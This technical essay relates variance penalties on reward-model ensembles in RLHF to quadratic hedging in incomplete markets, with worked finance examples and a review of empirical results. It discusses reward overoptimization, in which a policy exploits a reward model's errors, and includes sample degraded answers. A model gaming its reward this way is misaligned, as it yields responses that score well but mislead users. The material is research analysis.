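# Variance penalties on reward-model uncertainty, examined through quadratic hedging in incomplete markets

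## Reward models, unhedgeable risk and the variance penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models towards goals that nobody can write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or good sense. People compare responses, a second model (the reward model) learns from those comparisons to score any response, and the language model is then trained to earn high scores. The scores are estimates, and training pushes the language model towards responses whose scores are too high. One precaution is to subtract from each score a penalty for its uncertainty, usually a multiple of a variance.

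Traders face a similar problem. Someone who has promised a payment that depends on an uncertain price can offset part of the risk by trading but must bear the rest. Since the 1980s, financial mathematicians have studied strategies that minimize the expected square of this remaining risk, and they have learned much about when squared criteria go wrong, such as when prices jump. How much of this applies to language models depends on which quantity is squared in each field.

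### Training from human feedback

Training starts with comparisons because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, a human evaluator cannot give a paragraph of text a meaningful score but can reliably say which of two responses is better. "Reliably" is too strong, since *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts the typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75%.

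The next step fits a reward model, a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, standing in for human judgement. The usual fitting formula, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, turns the gap between two scores into a probability. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) gives the standard version. If r(x, a) is the score of response a to prompt x, then

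P(a₁ preferred to a₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂)])).

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as scores of 103 and 101. Since people compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt has its own zero point, which the data cannot determine.

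The last step trains the language model itself, which this literature calls the policy: a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts probability towards the ones that scored well. Unchecked, this can carry the policy a long way from the model it started as, the reference policy. The training objective therefore includes a charge for departure:

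average score − β × KL(policy, reference policy).

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions agree and grows as the policy puts weight on responses the reference policy would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence. Under the best policy for this objective, each response's probability is its reference probability times exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from this formula. An extra point of score makes a response about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. A one-point error in the reward model therefore has a modest effect in the first case but can dominate the policy in the second. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026)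 shows more generally that the effect of an imperfect reward grows exponentially as the KL penalty shrinks.

Overoptimization is training a policy past the point where the true quality of its responses starts to fall, even though the reward model's score keeps rising. The two rise together at first, but eventually training reaches responses that the reward model overrates. A KL penalty delays this by keeping the policy close to a reference policy. But the penalty depends only on distance from that policy, so it is the same whether the policy moves toward responses that the reward model scores accurately or equally far toward ones it scores unreliably. A penalty on the reward model's uncertainty is an attempt to distinguish these cases.

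### Claims, hedges and incomplete markets

An airline that has sold tickets for flights three months away knows roughly how much fuel it will need but not what the fuel will cost. In finance, the fuel bill is a claim, a random payment H due at a fixed date, and a hedge is a set of trades whose gains offset the claim. Yamat (2026), in *US carriers spent $6.5B on fuel in April*, reported that US airlines paid nearly $6.5 billion for fuel in April 2026, compared with about $3.6 billion for slightly more fuel a year earlier. That is roughly $4.10 a gallon, up from $2.30.

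An airline that needs jet fuel on a future date can remove its price risk by buying a contract for that quantity and date, if somebody sells one. A market is called complete if traders can reproduce every claim exactly. Many textbook models have this property, but real markets mostly lack it. If the airline can trade only crude oil, for example, its market is incomplete. Jet fuel is made from crude, so the two prices tend to move together, but refinery outages and local shortages open a gap between them, and a position in crude gives no protection against that gap. The movement in the gap is the unhedgeable part of the claim, meaning the component uncorrelated with anything that trading can produce.

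An example with invented numbers shows how the parts separate. Suppose a barrel of jet fuel costs $100, plus or minus $20 as crude moves and plus or minus another $6 as the gap moves, with all four combinations equally likely. An airline that sets aside $100 without hedging will be wrong by either $26 or $14, for an average squared error of 436. If it also buys a barrel of crude forward at a fair price, the $20 swings cancel and it is always wrong by $6, for an average squared error of 36. Buying half a barrel gives 136. Buying two gives 436 again, because the airline has replaced one bet on crude with the opposite one. No quantity of crude brings the error below 36, because crude can't offset the $6 swings.

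Mean-variance hedging generalizes this calculation. The trader chooses a starting sum and a self-financing strategy, meaning one with no money added or withdrawn before the end, to minimize the average squared difference between the claim's payoff and the strategy's final value. In a complete market that minimum is zero, and the cost of the exact hedge is the claim's only fair price. In an incomplete market a range of prices is defensible, and the trader needs a further criterion, such as squared error, to choose a strategy.

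It is an odd candidate in one respect, since it treats a surplus as just as bad as a shortfall. Airlines plainly do not, because they want protection against rising fuel prices while still benefiting if prices fall. The Straits Times' *As Iran war drags on, airlines pull back on fuel hedges* (2026) describes carriers cutting back on new hedges while fuel is expensive, for fear of being locked into high prices if the market falls.

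### The penalty, and three quantities called variance

Coste and colleagues applied a penalty of this squared kind to reward models. They trained an ensemble, several reward models fitted to the same data from different random seeds, and gave each response the score

mean across the ensemble − λ × variance across the ensemble,

where λ sets the degree of caution. The table below applies the rule to invented scores for three responses to one prompt, with λ at 0.1.

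| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Variance | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Response B | 9 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 18 | 4.2 |
| Response C | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.67 | 3.9 |

B has the higher mean score, but two reward models score it very highly and the third gives it zero, as one would expect if the first two had a blind spot. The variance penalty lowers B's score below A's.

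The rule calculates variance across each row of the table, which contains several reward models' scores for one response. This variance measures uncertainty only if the reward models share a zero point, and the Bradley-Terry formula does not supply one. For example, adding 9 to every score from Model 3 leaves the gaps between its scores unchanged, so the model fits the human comparisons exactly as well as before and still places B last by the same margins. But B now has a 9 from all three models and a variance of zero, while the variance of A rises to 18. B therefore wins by 9 to 6.2, so a change with no meaning in terms of human preferences has reversed the rule's original choice.

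Such offsets occur in practice. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models the same way and compared their scores on a scale from 1 to 20. On reasoning prompts, the variance across models of the better response's score averaged 4.71, while the variance of the gap between the better and worse responses averaged only 0.09. Nearly all of the disagreement therefore came from some models scoring both responses higher than other models did. On chat prompts the averages were 4.22 and 2.37, so a good part of the disagreement was about which response was better and by how much. Anyone applying the penalty to raw scores should first align the models' zero points, for example by subtracting each model's average score for the prompt. Otherwise part of the penalty will reflect arbitrary offsets from training.

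A second quantity, calculated down a column of the table, is the variance of one reward model's scores across the responses that the policy is likely to produce. If the three responses in the table are equally likely, this variance is 4.67 for Model 1. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call it reward variance and are concerned that there may be too little of it. Policy training raises the probability of responses that score above the average, so a reward model that gave the three responses 5.01, 5.02 and 5.00 might rank them perfectly and still provide almost no signal to learn from.

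Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to the variance of the reward across responses raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the bound ten times longer. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore improve true quality more slowly than a much less accurate one, and their experiments, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, support this. A penalty on ensemble disagreement concerns a different quantity, the variance across reward models for the same response, so these results don't count against it. Confusing the two would lead to the wrong advice, because low variance across reward models is reassuring, while low variance across responses can slow training.

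The third usage concerns training with several objectives at once. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) scores each response separately on several criteria, puts the scores on a common scale, and combines them with a rule that is approximately their mean minus a multiple of their variance. The paper specifies that this is variance across objectives, "not across rollouts", where a rollout is one sampled response. The arithmetic is the same as for a row in the table, except that the columns now stand for accuracy, completeness, formatting and so on. The penalty here discourages uneven scores, which are not evidence that any score is mistaken, because a response can be accurate but badly formatted.

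The variance in hedging theory is taken over future states of the world, weighted by their probabilities. Variance across an ensemble of reward models comes closest to that if we treat each model as a possible state of the world, a version of what people want that the evidence has not ruled out. This is a big assumption, because models fitted to the same comparisons from different random seeds are a fairly narrow sample of the ways human judgement might differ from the scores.

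### How far the published link with finance goes

Several papers on reward uncertainty borrow from finance, mostly from investment theory. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, note that their method resembles the Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, cites Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory and starts from the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum that a cautious investor would accept in place of a gamble. It is usually approximated as the mean minus a multiple of the squared uncertainty. Because this subtraction can turn a positive reward negative when uncertainty is large, Singha instead divides the reward by one plus a multiple of the uncertainty.

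Hahami and colleagues go further and derive the penalty. They imagine an adversary who may replace the believed distribution of a response's score with a worse one, but who pays β for each unit of KL divergence between the two. The worst the adversary can do leaves the response with an effective score of

−β log E[exp(−score/β)],

which mathematical finance knows as the entropic risk measure. When the scores follow a normal distribution, this equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The coefficient λ then stops being a free choice and becomes 1/(2β), at least if the adversary's β is the same as the β in the KL penalty on the policy. The two play different roles, and Hahami and colleagues tie them together for simplicity. The derivation contains no trading. There is no claim to cover and no hedge, so it cannot separate a part of the risk that trading could remove from a part that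 must remain.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws an older analogy from economics, comparing a misspecified reward to a contract that fails to provide for every contingency. This differs from the incompleteness of a market, which has too few assets to cover every claim. *Certifying Reward Alignment in Portfolio Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead applies a question from alignment to finance, examining whether the reward used to train a trading agent leads to the decisions that the investor's mandate was meant to produce.

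No published paper appears to derive a penalty on reward-model uncertainty from the theory of hedging in incomplete markets. The following sections compare the two fields in detail using theorems and experiments from the literature, but the mapping between the fields is new and deserves more suspicion than the published results.

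## A two-step option that cannot be fully hedged

Even a market with one asset and two trading dates can leave a trader with risk that no hedge removes. The mathematician Martin Schweizer built an example of this size. The price moves twice, independently, each time by +1 with probability 1/4, 0 with probability 1/4 or −1 with probability 1/2. The claim H is the square of the total movement, so the trader owes 4 if the price ends two away from its start, 1 if it ends one away, and nothing if it ends where it began.

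The average payment is 1.625. A trader who set that sum aside and never traded would face an average squared error of 2.73. Trading can remove most of this error, and the amount removed depends partly on the price's drift, which is an average fall of 1/4 per move.

### Fitting a line to three moves

Written as a formula, quadratic hedging minimizes

E[(H − v − gains)²],

where v is the starting sum, E stands for the average over all outcomes, and the gains are each holding multiplied by the move that follows it. A negative holding, or short position, earns money when the price falls.

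If the first move leaves the price where it started, the trader owes 1 if the price rises or falls on the second move and 0 if it stays the same. Plotted against the second move, these three payments form a V. The trader's account is v plus the holding times the move, which is a straight line. No straight line passes through all three points, so every hedge fails to match at least one payment. If the price could only rise or fall, there would be two points, a line would fit them exactly, and the market would be complete.

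The line with the smallest average squared miss is the ordinary regression line. Its slope is the hedge ratio,

Cov(H, ΔX) / Var(ΔX),

where ΔX is the move. In the jet fuel example the covariance and the variance were both 400, which is why one barrel of crude per barrel of jet fuel was the right amount. Here the covariance is −1/16 and the variance 11/16, so the trader should hold −1/11 of a unit. The best starting sum is the average payment less the average trading gain, or 3/4 − 1/44 = 8/11.

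This hedge falls short by 4/11 after a rise, overshoots by 8/11 after no move and falls short by 2/11 after a fall. Weighted by their probabilities, the misses average zero, and their average square is 2/11. They are also uncorrelated with the move, so the trader can't reduce their average square by changing the holding. The payment therefore splits into a constant (8/11), a trading gain, and an unhedgeable part of 4/11, −8/11 or 2/11.

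Mathematicians call this a projection. Each random payoff can be treated as a point in space, where the distance between two payoffs is the square root of their average squared difference. The payoffs that trading can produce form a flat surface, and H lies off it. The best hedge is the point on the surface closest to H, and the unhedgeable part is the perpendicular line from that point to H. The same geometry applies to any number of dates and assets. Schweizer (2010) points out in *Mean-Variance Hedging* that the hard part is usually finding an explicit description of the strategy that reaches the closest point.

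The starting sum of 8/11 is also the average payment if a rise, no move and a fall have probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11, which give the price no drift. In *Hedging by sequential regressions revisited*, Černý and Kallsen (2009) derive these adjusted probabilities from the regression. They also show that the starting sum is the price the claim would have under the capital asset pricing model, the standard theory of how market risk affects returns, if the traded asset were the whole market. The adjusted probabilities can turn negative when prices jump, a problem that a later section discusses.

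### Two responses to a shortfall

With two moves, the trader can run the regression backwards from the end. If the first move takes the price to x, the hedge ratio for the second move is 2x − 1/11, which is 21/11 after a rise, −1/11 after no move and −23/11 after a fall. After a rise, the trader will owe 4, 1 or 0 depending on the next move, so the payment climbs steeply with the price and the trader needs to hold nearly two units to hedge it. After a fall, the payment shrinks as the price rises, so the trader needs to be short just over two units.

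The regression also gives the sum the trader needs before the second move, which is 19/11 after a rise or a fall and 8/11 after no move. That sum becomes the claim to hedge over the first move. The same calculation gives a first holding of −1/11 and a starting sum of 16/11, or about 1.45. The starting sum is less than the average payment of 1.625 because the hedge is expected to make money.

After the first move, the account has changed by at most 1/11 from its starting value of 16/11, but the sum needed has changed by more. The trader is 4/11 short after a rise, has 8/11 more than needed after no move, and is 2/11 short after a fall.

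Local risk-minimization fills the gap with outside cash. Föllmer and Sondermann introduced the approach in 1986 for prices without drift, and Schweizer extended it to prices with drift in 1988 and 1991. The trader pays in 4/11 or 2/11 when short and withdraws 8/11 when over, then does the same after the second move, and so meets the claim exactly. These payments average zero at every step, but their size is random, and that is where the risk now sits. Adding up the pieces gives

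H = 16/11 + trading gains + unhedgeable part,

where the unhedgeable part is the total cash that the trader has had to put in. This is the Föllmer-Schweizer decomposition of the claim. At each step its last term averages zero and is uncorrelated with the price move.

Mean-variance hedging allows no outside cash, so the hedge generally misses the target at the end. Bouleau and Lamberton (1989) studied this version, as did Duffie and Richardson in *Mean-variance hedging in continuous time* (1991). If a trader keeps the step-by-step hedge ratios but never adds cash, the final miss is the sum of the misses from the two steps. These are uncorrelated, so their average squares add: 2/11 + 2/11 = 4/11, or 24/66.

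A different choice at the second step does better. Černý and Kallsen show that the best self-financing holding is

step-by-step ratio + a × (sum needed − sum in the account),

where a is the average move divided by the average squared move. In this example a is −1/4 divided by 3/4, which is −1/3. The first holding stays at −1/11, because the trader starts with exactly the right sum, but the second changes.

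| First move | Sum needed | Sum in account | Step-by-step second holding | Best self-financing second holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 19/11 | 15/11 | 21/11 (1.91) | 59/33 (1.79) |
| 0 | 8/11 | 16/11 | −1/11 (−0.09) | 5/33 (0.15) |
| −1 | 19/11 | 17/11 | −23/11 (−2.09) | −71/33 (−2.15) |

The price tends to fall, so a trader who is short of cash can expect to recover some of the shortfall by holding less of the asset. This multiplies the average squared effect of the first miss by 11/12. The total is then 11/12 × 2/11 + 2/11 = 23/66.

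In the middle row, where the price has not moved, the account holds 8/11 too much, and the best plan is to buy the asset even though its price is expected to fall. The trader accepts an expected loss to shrink the surplus, because squared error penalizes surpluses as well as shortfalls.

The gain over the step-by-step ratios is also small. Both approaches remove about 87% of the error the trader would face without hedging, and the better one leaves 1/24, or about 4%, less error than the other. Černý and Kallsen find a similar gap for a call option, a contract that pays the amount by which a share price exceeds a set level. In their two-step market, where the share returns 10% per step on average, the average squared error falls by 5%, from 23.95 to 22.76.

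Even this gain requires knowing the drift. If the trader uses the holdings in the table but rises and falls actually have probability 3/8 each, the average squared error is 0.407, compared with 0.389 for the step-by-step ratios. A wrong belief about the drift raises the error here by about as much as a correct one lowers it. This matters because average returns are much harder to estimate than variances. Huang, Jia and Zhou (2024), in *Mean–Variance Portfolio Selection by Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, note that estimating drift accurately takes unrealistically large datasets even in the simplest models.

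There is still a good case for the self-financing version. Černý and Kallsen argue that a trader ultimately cares about the total error, not the error on each day. They also prove that in discrete time the self-financing version has a solution whenever the market offers no riskless profit, and they construct a two-step market where the step-by-step method fails completely.

### Why a trader would abandon the better plan

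Suppose the trader wants to minimize the variance of the final error. At the start, this is the same as minimizing the average squared error, because the best choice of v makes the average error zero. The trader therefore chooses the plan in the table's last column. But if the trader minimizes variance again after the first move, the step-by-step ratio is now the best choice. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the trader no longer wants to follow the original plan, even though the criterion is the same and the plan allowed for everything that has happened.

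The total variance formula explains why. It splits the variance of the final error into the average variance that remains after the first move and the variance of the error the trader expects at that point.

| Plan | Average variance remaining after the first move | Variance of the expected error after the first move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step ratios, no outside cash | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.364 |
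| Best self-financing plan | 0.196 | 0.153 | 0.348 |

The better plan accepts a little more variance in the second step to offset some of the first step's, which is worthwhile at the start. Once the first move has happened, though, its effect on the account is known, so there is no variance left to offset. The trader would then be taking extra risk for a benefit that is no longer part of the criterion. Czichowsky (2012), in *Time-Consistent Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection in Discrete and Continuous Time*, gives the same explanation for an investor who maximizes mean minus a multiple of variance.

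Squared error avoids this problem if the trader keeps the original target. After a rise, a trader who is 4/11 short and minimizes the average squared distance between the final account and H, without adding cash, still chooses the planned 59/33. The shortfall counts toward squared error but not variance, which measures spread around what the trader now expects. A shortfall of 4/11 that the trader already expects adds nothing to that spread. Czichowsky uses this difference to solve the variance problem by replacing it with a squared-error problem, which standard backward calculation can handle, and then converting the answer back.

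The trader can either commit to the original plan or choose only among plans that they will actually carry out. Basak and Chabakauri take the second approach in *Dynamic hedging in incomplete markets* (2012), deriving formulas for the minimum-variance hedges of a trader who cannot make a binding commitment. In Schweizer's example, this approach gives the step-by-step ratios again, so consistency makes the total worse by 1/66.

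The two approaches conflict only when a market has both drift and risk that trading cannot remove. If a rise and a fall each have probability 3/8, the average move is zero and so is the factor a. No holding can then change the expected error, so there is no reason to adjust for a past shortfall. Both approaches start with 3/2 and hold nothing at first. They then hold 2, 0 or −2 units depending on the first move, and both end with an average squared error of 3/8. In a complete market, the account always contains exactly what the trader needs, so there is no shortfall to correct.

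### Hedging the number 1

The adjustment for a past shortfall is an investment: a bet on the drift that is proportional to the shortfall and does not depend on how the claim will move. Černý and Kallsen (2007), in *On the Structure of General Mean-Variance Hedging Strategies*, prove that in very general markets, including ones with jumps, the best strategy is always a pure hedge plus an investment that depends on how far the account is from where it should be.

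They find the investment part by solving a problem with no risky claim in it:

minimize E[(1 − gains)²].

In the pure investment problem, the trader starts with nothing and tries to finish with 1. This can be described as hedging a claim that always pays 1. Since that payment is certain, there are no fluctuations to offset, and the trader can get closer to the target only by making money.

In Schweizer's market, the solution is to hold −1/3 times the remaining distance to the target. The trader begins 1/3 of a unit short. If the price rises, the trader loses 1/3, is 4/3 from the target, and increases the short position to 4/9. If the price falls, the trader gains 1/3, is 2/3 from the target, and reduces the short position to 2/9. Because the target is fixed, the trader bets more after a loss and less after a gain.

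The average gain is 0.16 and its standard deviation is 0.37. Their ratio, the Sharpe ratio, is 0.44, the highest any strategy in this market can achieve. Černý and Kallsen prove that, in general, if L is the smallest achievable value of E[(1 − gains)²], the best possible Sharpe ratio is √(1/L − 1). Here L is (11/12)², or about 0.84. L is lower when investment opportunities are better, and it is exactly 1 when there is no drift.

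The same quantity, L, measures how much a hedger's current errors matter. The 11/12 that multiplied the first step's risk was the value of L with one move to go. In a more complicated market, L depends on what has happened so far. Černý and Kallsen give an example in which the share has a positive expected return after a large first rise but none otherwise. L is 0.9 after the large rise and 1 in the other states, so the same squared error counts a tenth less after the rise, when the trader has a better chance of making it up. The hedge must account for these weights from the start, which matters when a market can switch between regimes.

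The investment problem also gives the answer to a more familiar one. Suppose an investor with no claim to cover maximizes

mean of final wealth − λ × variance of final wealth.

Czichowsky shows that the best plan is the pure investment strategy multiplied by a constant that shrinks as λ grows. In Schweizer's market with λ = 1/2, the constant is 144/121. The investor starts 48/121 short and plans to be 64/121 short after a rise, 48/121 after no move and 32/121 after a fall. But an investor who solved the problem again after the first move would go 44/121 short in every case, because neither the next move nor the criterion depends on past gains. A variance penalty on wealth is therefore enough to cause time inconsistency, even without a claim.

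Huang and colleagues use reinforcement learning to find this kind of plan, fixed in advance, without first estimating how the market behaves. They replace the variance problem with one that minimizes the average squared distance between final wealth and a target, and adjust the target until average final wealth matches the required level. Their algorithm trades, observes the result and updates its rule. In the simplest version, the average position is proportional to the distance between current wealth and the target, as in the two-step example. For a standard market model, they prove that the algorithm's total shortfall in Sharpe ratio, relative to an investor who knows the market perfectly, grows more slowly than the number of training rounds.

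They also tested a modified version against 14 other methods on S&P 500 shares from 2000 to 2020. It beat the conventional approach of estimating a continuous-time market model and then solving for the best strategy on every measure they used. One advantage is that it needs no separate estimate of the drift, though what it learns still depends on past returns.

### Which problem a reward penalty resembles

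Hedging and investment both lead to projections, and *The law of one price in quadratic hedging and mean-variance portfolio selection* (Černý and Czichowsky, 2025) studies them together. But an asset's volatility matters very differently in the two problems. The hedger in Schweizer's example holds 21/11 units after a rise because the asset's swings match those of the claim. An investor with the same beliefs and no claim would short that asset. A volatile asset can reduce the hedger's risk, but an investor who starts with nothing at risk can only add risk, and needs a higher average return in exchange.

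A variance penalty on reward scores puts a language model in the investor's position. But the penalty that Coste and colleagues tested has no counterpart to H, a random payment that exists before the policy makes a choice and that the choice could offset, so disagreement among reward models about a response can only lower its score.

One could construct a claim by penalizing the variance, across reward models, of the gap between the new policy's score and the reference policy's score. The reference policy's score would then serve as H. A practical advantage is that the arbitrary offsets between reward models would cancel. But the hedging problem is trivial, because the reference policy reproduces its own score exactly under every reward model. The claim has no unhedgeable part, and the only reason to depart from the perfect hedge is to earn a higher mean score, which is still an investment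 decision measured against a benchmark.

The time inconsistency arises because a trader learns something between one decision and the next. A penalty on a finished response, scored by a fixed ensemble, involves only one date, so the inconsistency does not automatically carry over either. A problem closer to the trader's would arise if developers collected new comparisons partway through training and refitted the reward models, because the variance the policy faced would then change.

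## Five reward models and a penalty on their disagreement

Coste and colleagues brought the variance penalty to language-model training in October 2023, in the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimization. They tested three ways of combining the scores r₁ to r_k, which k reward models give to the same response, into a single reward.

| Objective | Reward for the response |
|---|---|
| Mean | (r₁ + … + r_k) / k |
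| Worst-case optimization | the lowest of r₁, …, r_k |
| Uncertainty-weighted optimization | mean − λ × variance across the k scores |

The mean offers little protection, because one model's large overestimate still raises the average. The worst case works as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. It needs no tuning but ignores every score except the lowest. Hahami and colleagues later showed that the mean and the worst case are extremes of the entropic formula they derived for an adversary who can distort the scores. The formula gives the mean when distortion is very heavily penalized and the worst case when it is barely penalized. The variance penalty approximates the cases in between.

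### The 2023 experiment

Studying overoptimization with human judges is expensive, because someone has to evaluate the policy's responses at every stage of training. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had avoided this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, then scores the policy trained with those smaller models. Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 1.4 billion, and reward models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. They ran the experiment once with correct labels and once with 25% of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

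Each ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same 46,000 prompts with the same settings. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. Some of the reward models still led to overoptimization while others did not, and their error on held-out comparisons did not predict which. In one set, the model with the highest error did not lead to overoptimization, but some with lower errors did. Nobody could have picked the good model in advance, which is the usual reason to diversify.

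The simpler of the two optimization methods, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. The distance between the distribution of returned responses and the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 8.4 at the largest n used, 12,500. With correct labels, all three ensemble objectives improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the gain was up to about 75%. With these noisy labels, optimizing the mean still led to overoptimization, but using the worst case or the variance penalty did not.

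Reward scores have no natural zero, so these percentages are hard to interpret. Win rates are clearer, and they also show how much of the benefit comes from averaging alone. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the gold model scored the ensemble's response higher than a single reward model's, when 25% of labels were wrong and λ was 0.5.

| Method | Size of each reward model | Mean | Mean minus variance penalty |
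|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2 | 63.1 |

For best-of-n, averaging five models brings most of the gain, and the penalty adds between 0.4 and 3.6 points. For PPO, the penalty adds 7 or 8 points. This is probably because best-of-n can only choose among responses the original policy writes, while PPO can train the policy to write responses it would almost never have written before, and the reward models' training data includes fewer examples like these.

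Under PPO, both cautious objectives reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which did not noticeably reduce performance. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 0.2, and the policy ended up considerably worse. Combining a cautious objective with the small KL penalty remained stable when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000.

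With noisy labels, the variance across the ensemble grew about 2.5 times during training when the policy maximized the models' mean reward, because the policy moved towards responses on which the models disagreed. With a variance penalty at λ = 0.1, the variance grew by only about 20%, as the theory of the penalty would suggest.

The sample answers help clarify what "prevented" means here. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained by PPO on a single reward model named the right one, then kept repeating that it was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty gave a shorter answer without the repetition, but placed the airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. The penalty removed a symptom of overoptimization without making the answer true. Neither the ensemble nor a 7-billion-parameter gold model is reliable for checking an airport's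 location.

### What larger tests have found since

Coste and colleagues asked others to repeat the work on different data and with larger models. Several groups have since done so, usually while testing a method of their own, and their results are much less favourable.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of three sizes, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with four models in each ensemble. Most established methods still overoptimized, and Dai and colleagues single out ensembles for failing on unfamiliar responses. They call a response unfamiliar if it contains a word or word fragment that the reward model's training data would not support at that point. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between familiar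 responses but only 58.1% of those between unfamiliar ones, and the share of unfamiliar responses grew during training. An ensemble helps on unfamiliar responses only if its members disagree, and they may all overrate the same response.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, came closest to the original design. They used five 8-billion-parameter reward models, kept λ at 0.5, and trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO. A language model judged the policy's answers against GPT-4o's.

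| Reward | Step at which win rate peaked | Peak win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Mean of five | 896 | 47.0% |
| Worst case of five | 896 | 50.3% |
| Mean minus variance penalty | 896 | 47.8% |

The ensembles delayed the decline, but the plain mean did so as well as the penalty. The penalized policy never matched the unpenalized policy's peak win rate, so if training had been stopped at the right moment, one reward model would have done slightly better. The differences in peak win rate are small and may be noise.

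A second experiment in the same paper suggests why the penalty did so little. Sun and colleagues measured the standard deviation across the five models on ordinary chat and then on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text, which were unlike the training data. The standard deviation was about the same on all of them, and a penalty on disagreement cannot steer a policy away from unfamiliar text if the models don't disagree more on it.

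The most detailed comparison is in Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They measured how often a gold model preferred the policy's response to a human-written one on two tasks: summarizing Reddit posts and following general instructions from AlpacaFarm, which Coste and colleagues had also used. The penalized version used an ensemble of three reward models.

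| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | One reward model, no variance penalty | Three reward models, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 |

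On the instructions, ordinary training made the policy worse, while training with the penalty left it roughly where it had started. On the summaries, ordinary training helped in every case, and adding the penalty lowered performance by 7 to 26 points.

This comparison somewhat disadvantages the penalty. Ono and colleagues used smaller reward models in the ensemble so that the three together would be about as large as the single one, and Coste and colleagues had already found three models did noticeably worse than four or five. Four of the six penalized results also come from a single training run. But Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by its gold win rate, which should have prevented a badly chosen λ, and larger reward models did not fix the worst result, on Pythia 1B.

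The quality of the reward models may matter more than the rule for combining them. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and found that the model's size and starting point made the most difference. Most earlier work started from general-purpose language models and would probably have done better starting from models already tuned to score responses.

On this evidence, the penalty can limit the damage when training would otherwise go wrong, but it often makes the policy somewhat worse when training would have gone well. It has not reliably produced a better policy than the best unpenalized one.

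### The units of λ

Sun and colleagues reused λ = 0.5 with different reward models, but the same value generally doesn't produce the same degree of caution across models. If scores are in points, their variance is in points squared, so λ must be in units of one over points for the subtraction to make sense. Changing the size of a point therefore changes how much caution a given λ produces.

In the earlier table, with λ at 0.1, response A beat the disputed response B by 5.0 to 4.2. Dividing every score by ten lowers A's penalized score to 0.5. B then has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.18, which give it a penalized score of 0.582, so B wins even though only the scale has changed. Raising λ to 1 restores the original choice.

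An investor who switches from dollars to cents has the same problem, but knows the exchange rate and can convert λ. Reward scores have no such known rate. The Bradley-Terry formula does fix the size of a point by tying each gap between scores to a probability, but the fitted gaps depend on how consistent the labels were. Suppose the better response always wins, but a quarter of the labels are then flipped. The right probability is 75%, a gap of about 1.1 points, however much better the response is. Without the flipped labels, the right probability is 100%, so fitting keeps widening the gap for as long as training lasts. The same λ can therefore represent quite different degrees of caution in the clean and noisy halves of a single experiment.

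Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well, which makes the problem less urgent in their set-up but is little evidence that a given λ would work in another. Sun and colleagues, using their own uncertainty measure, found that the choice of weight mattered much more. A weight of 10 worked best, and a weight of 50 stopped the policy from learning a stable strategy.

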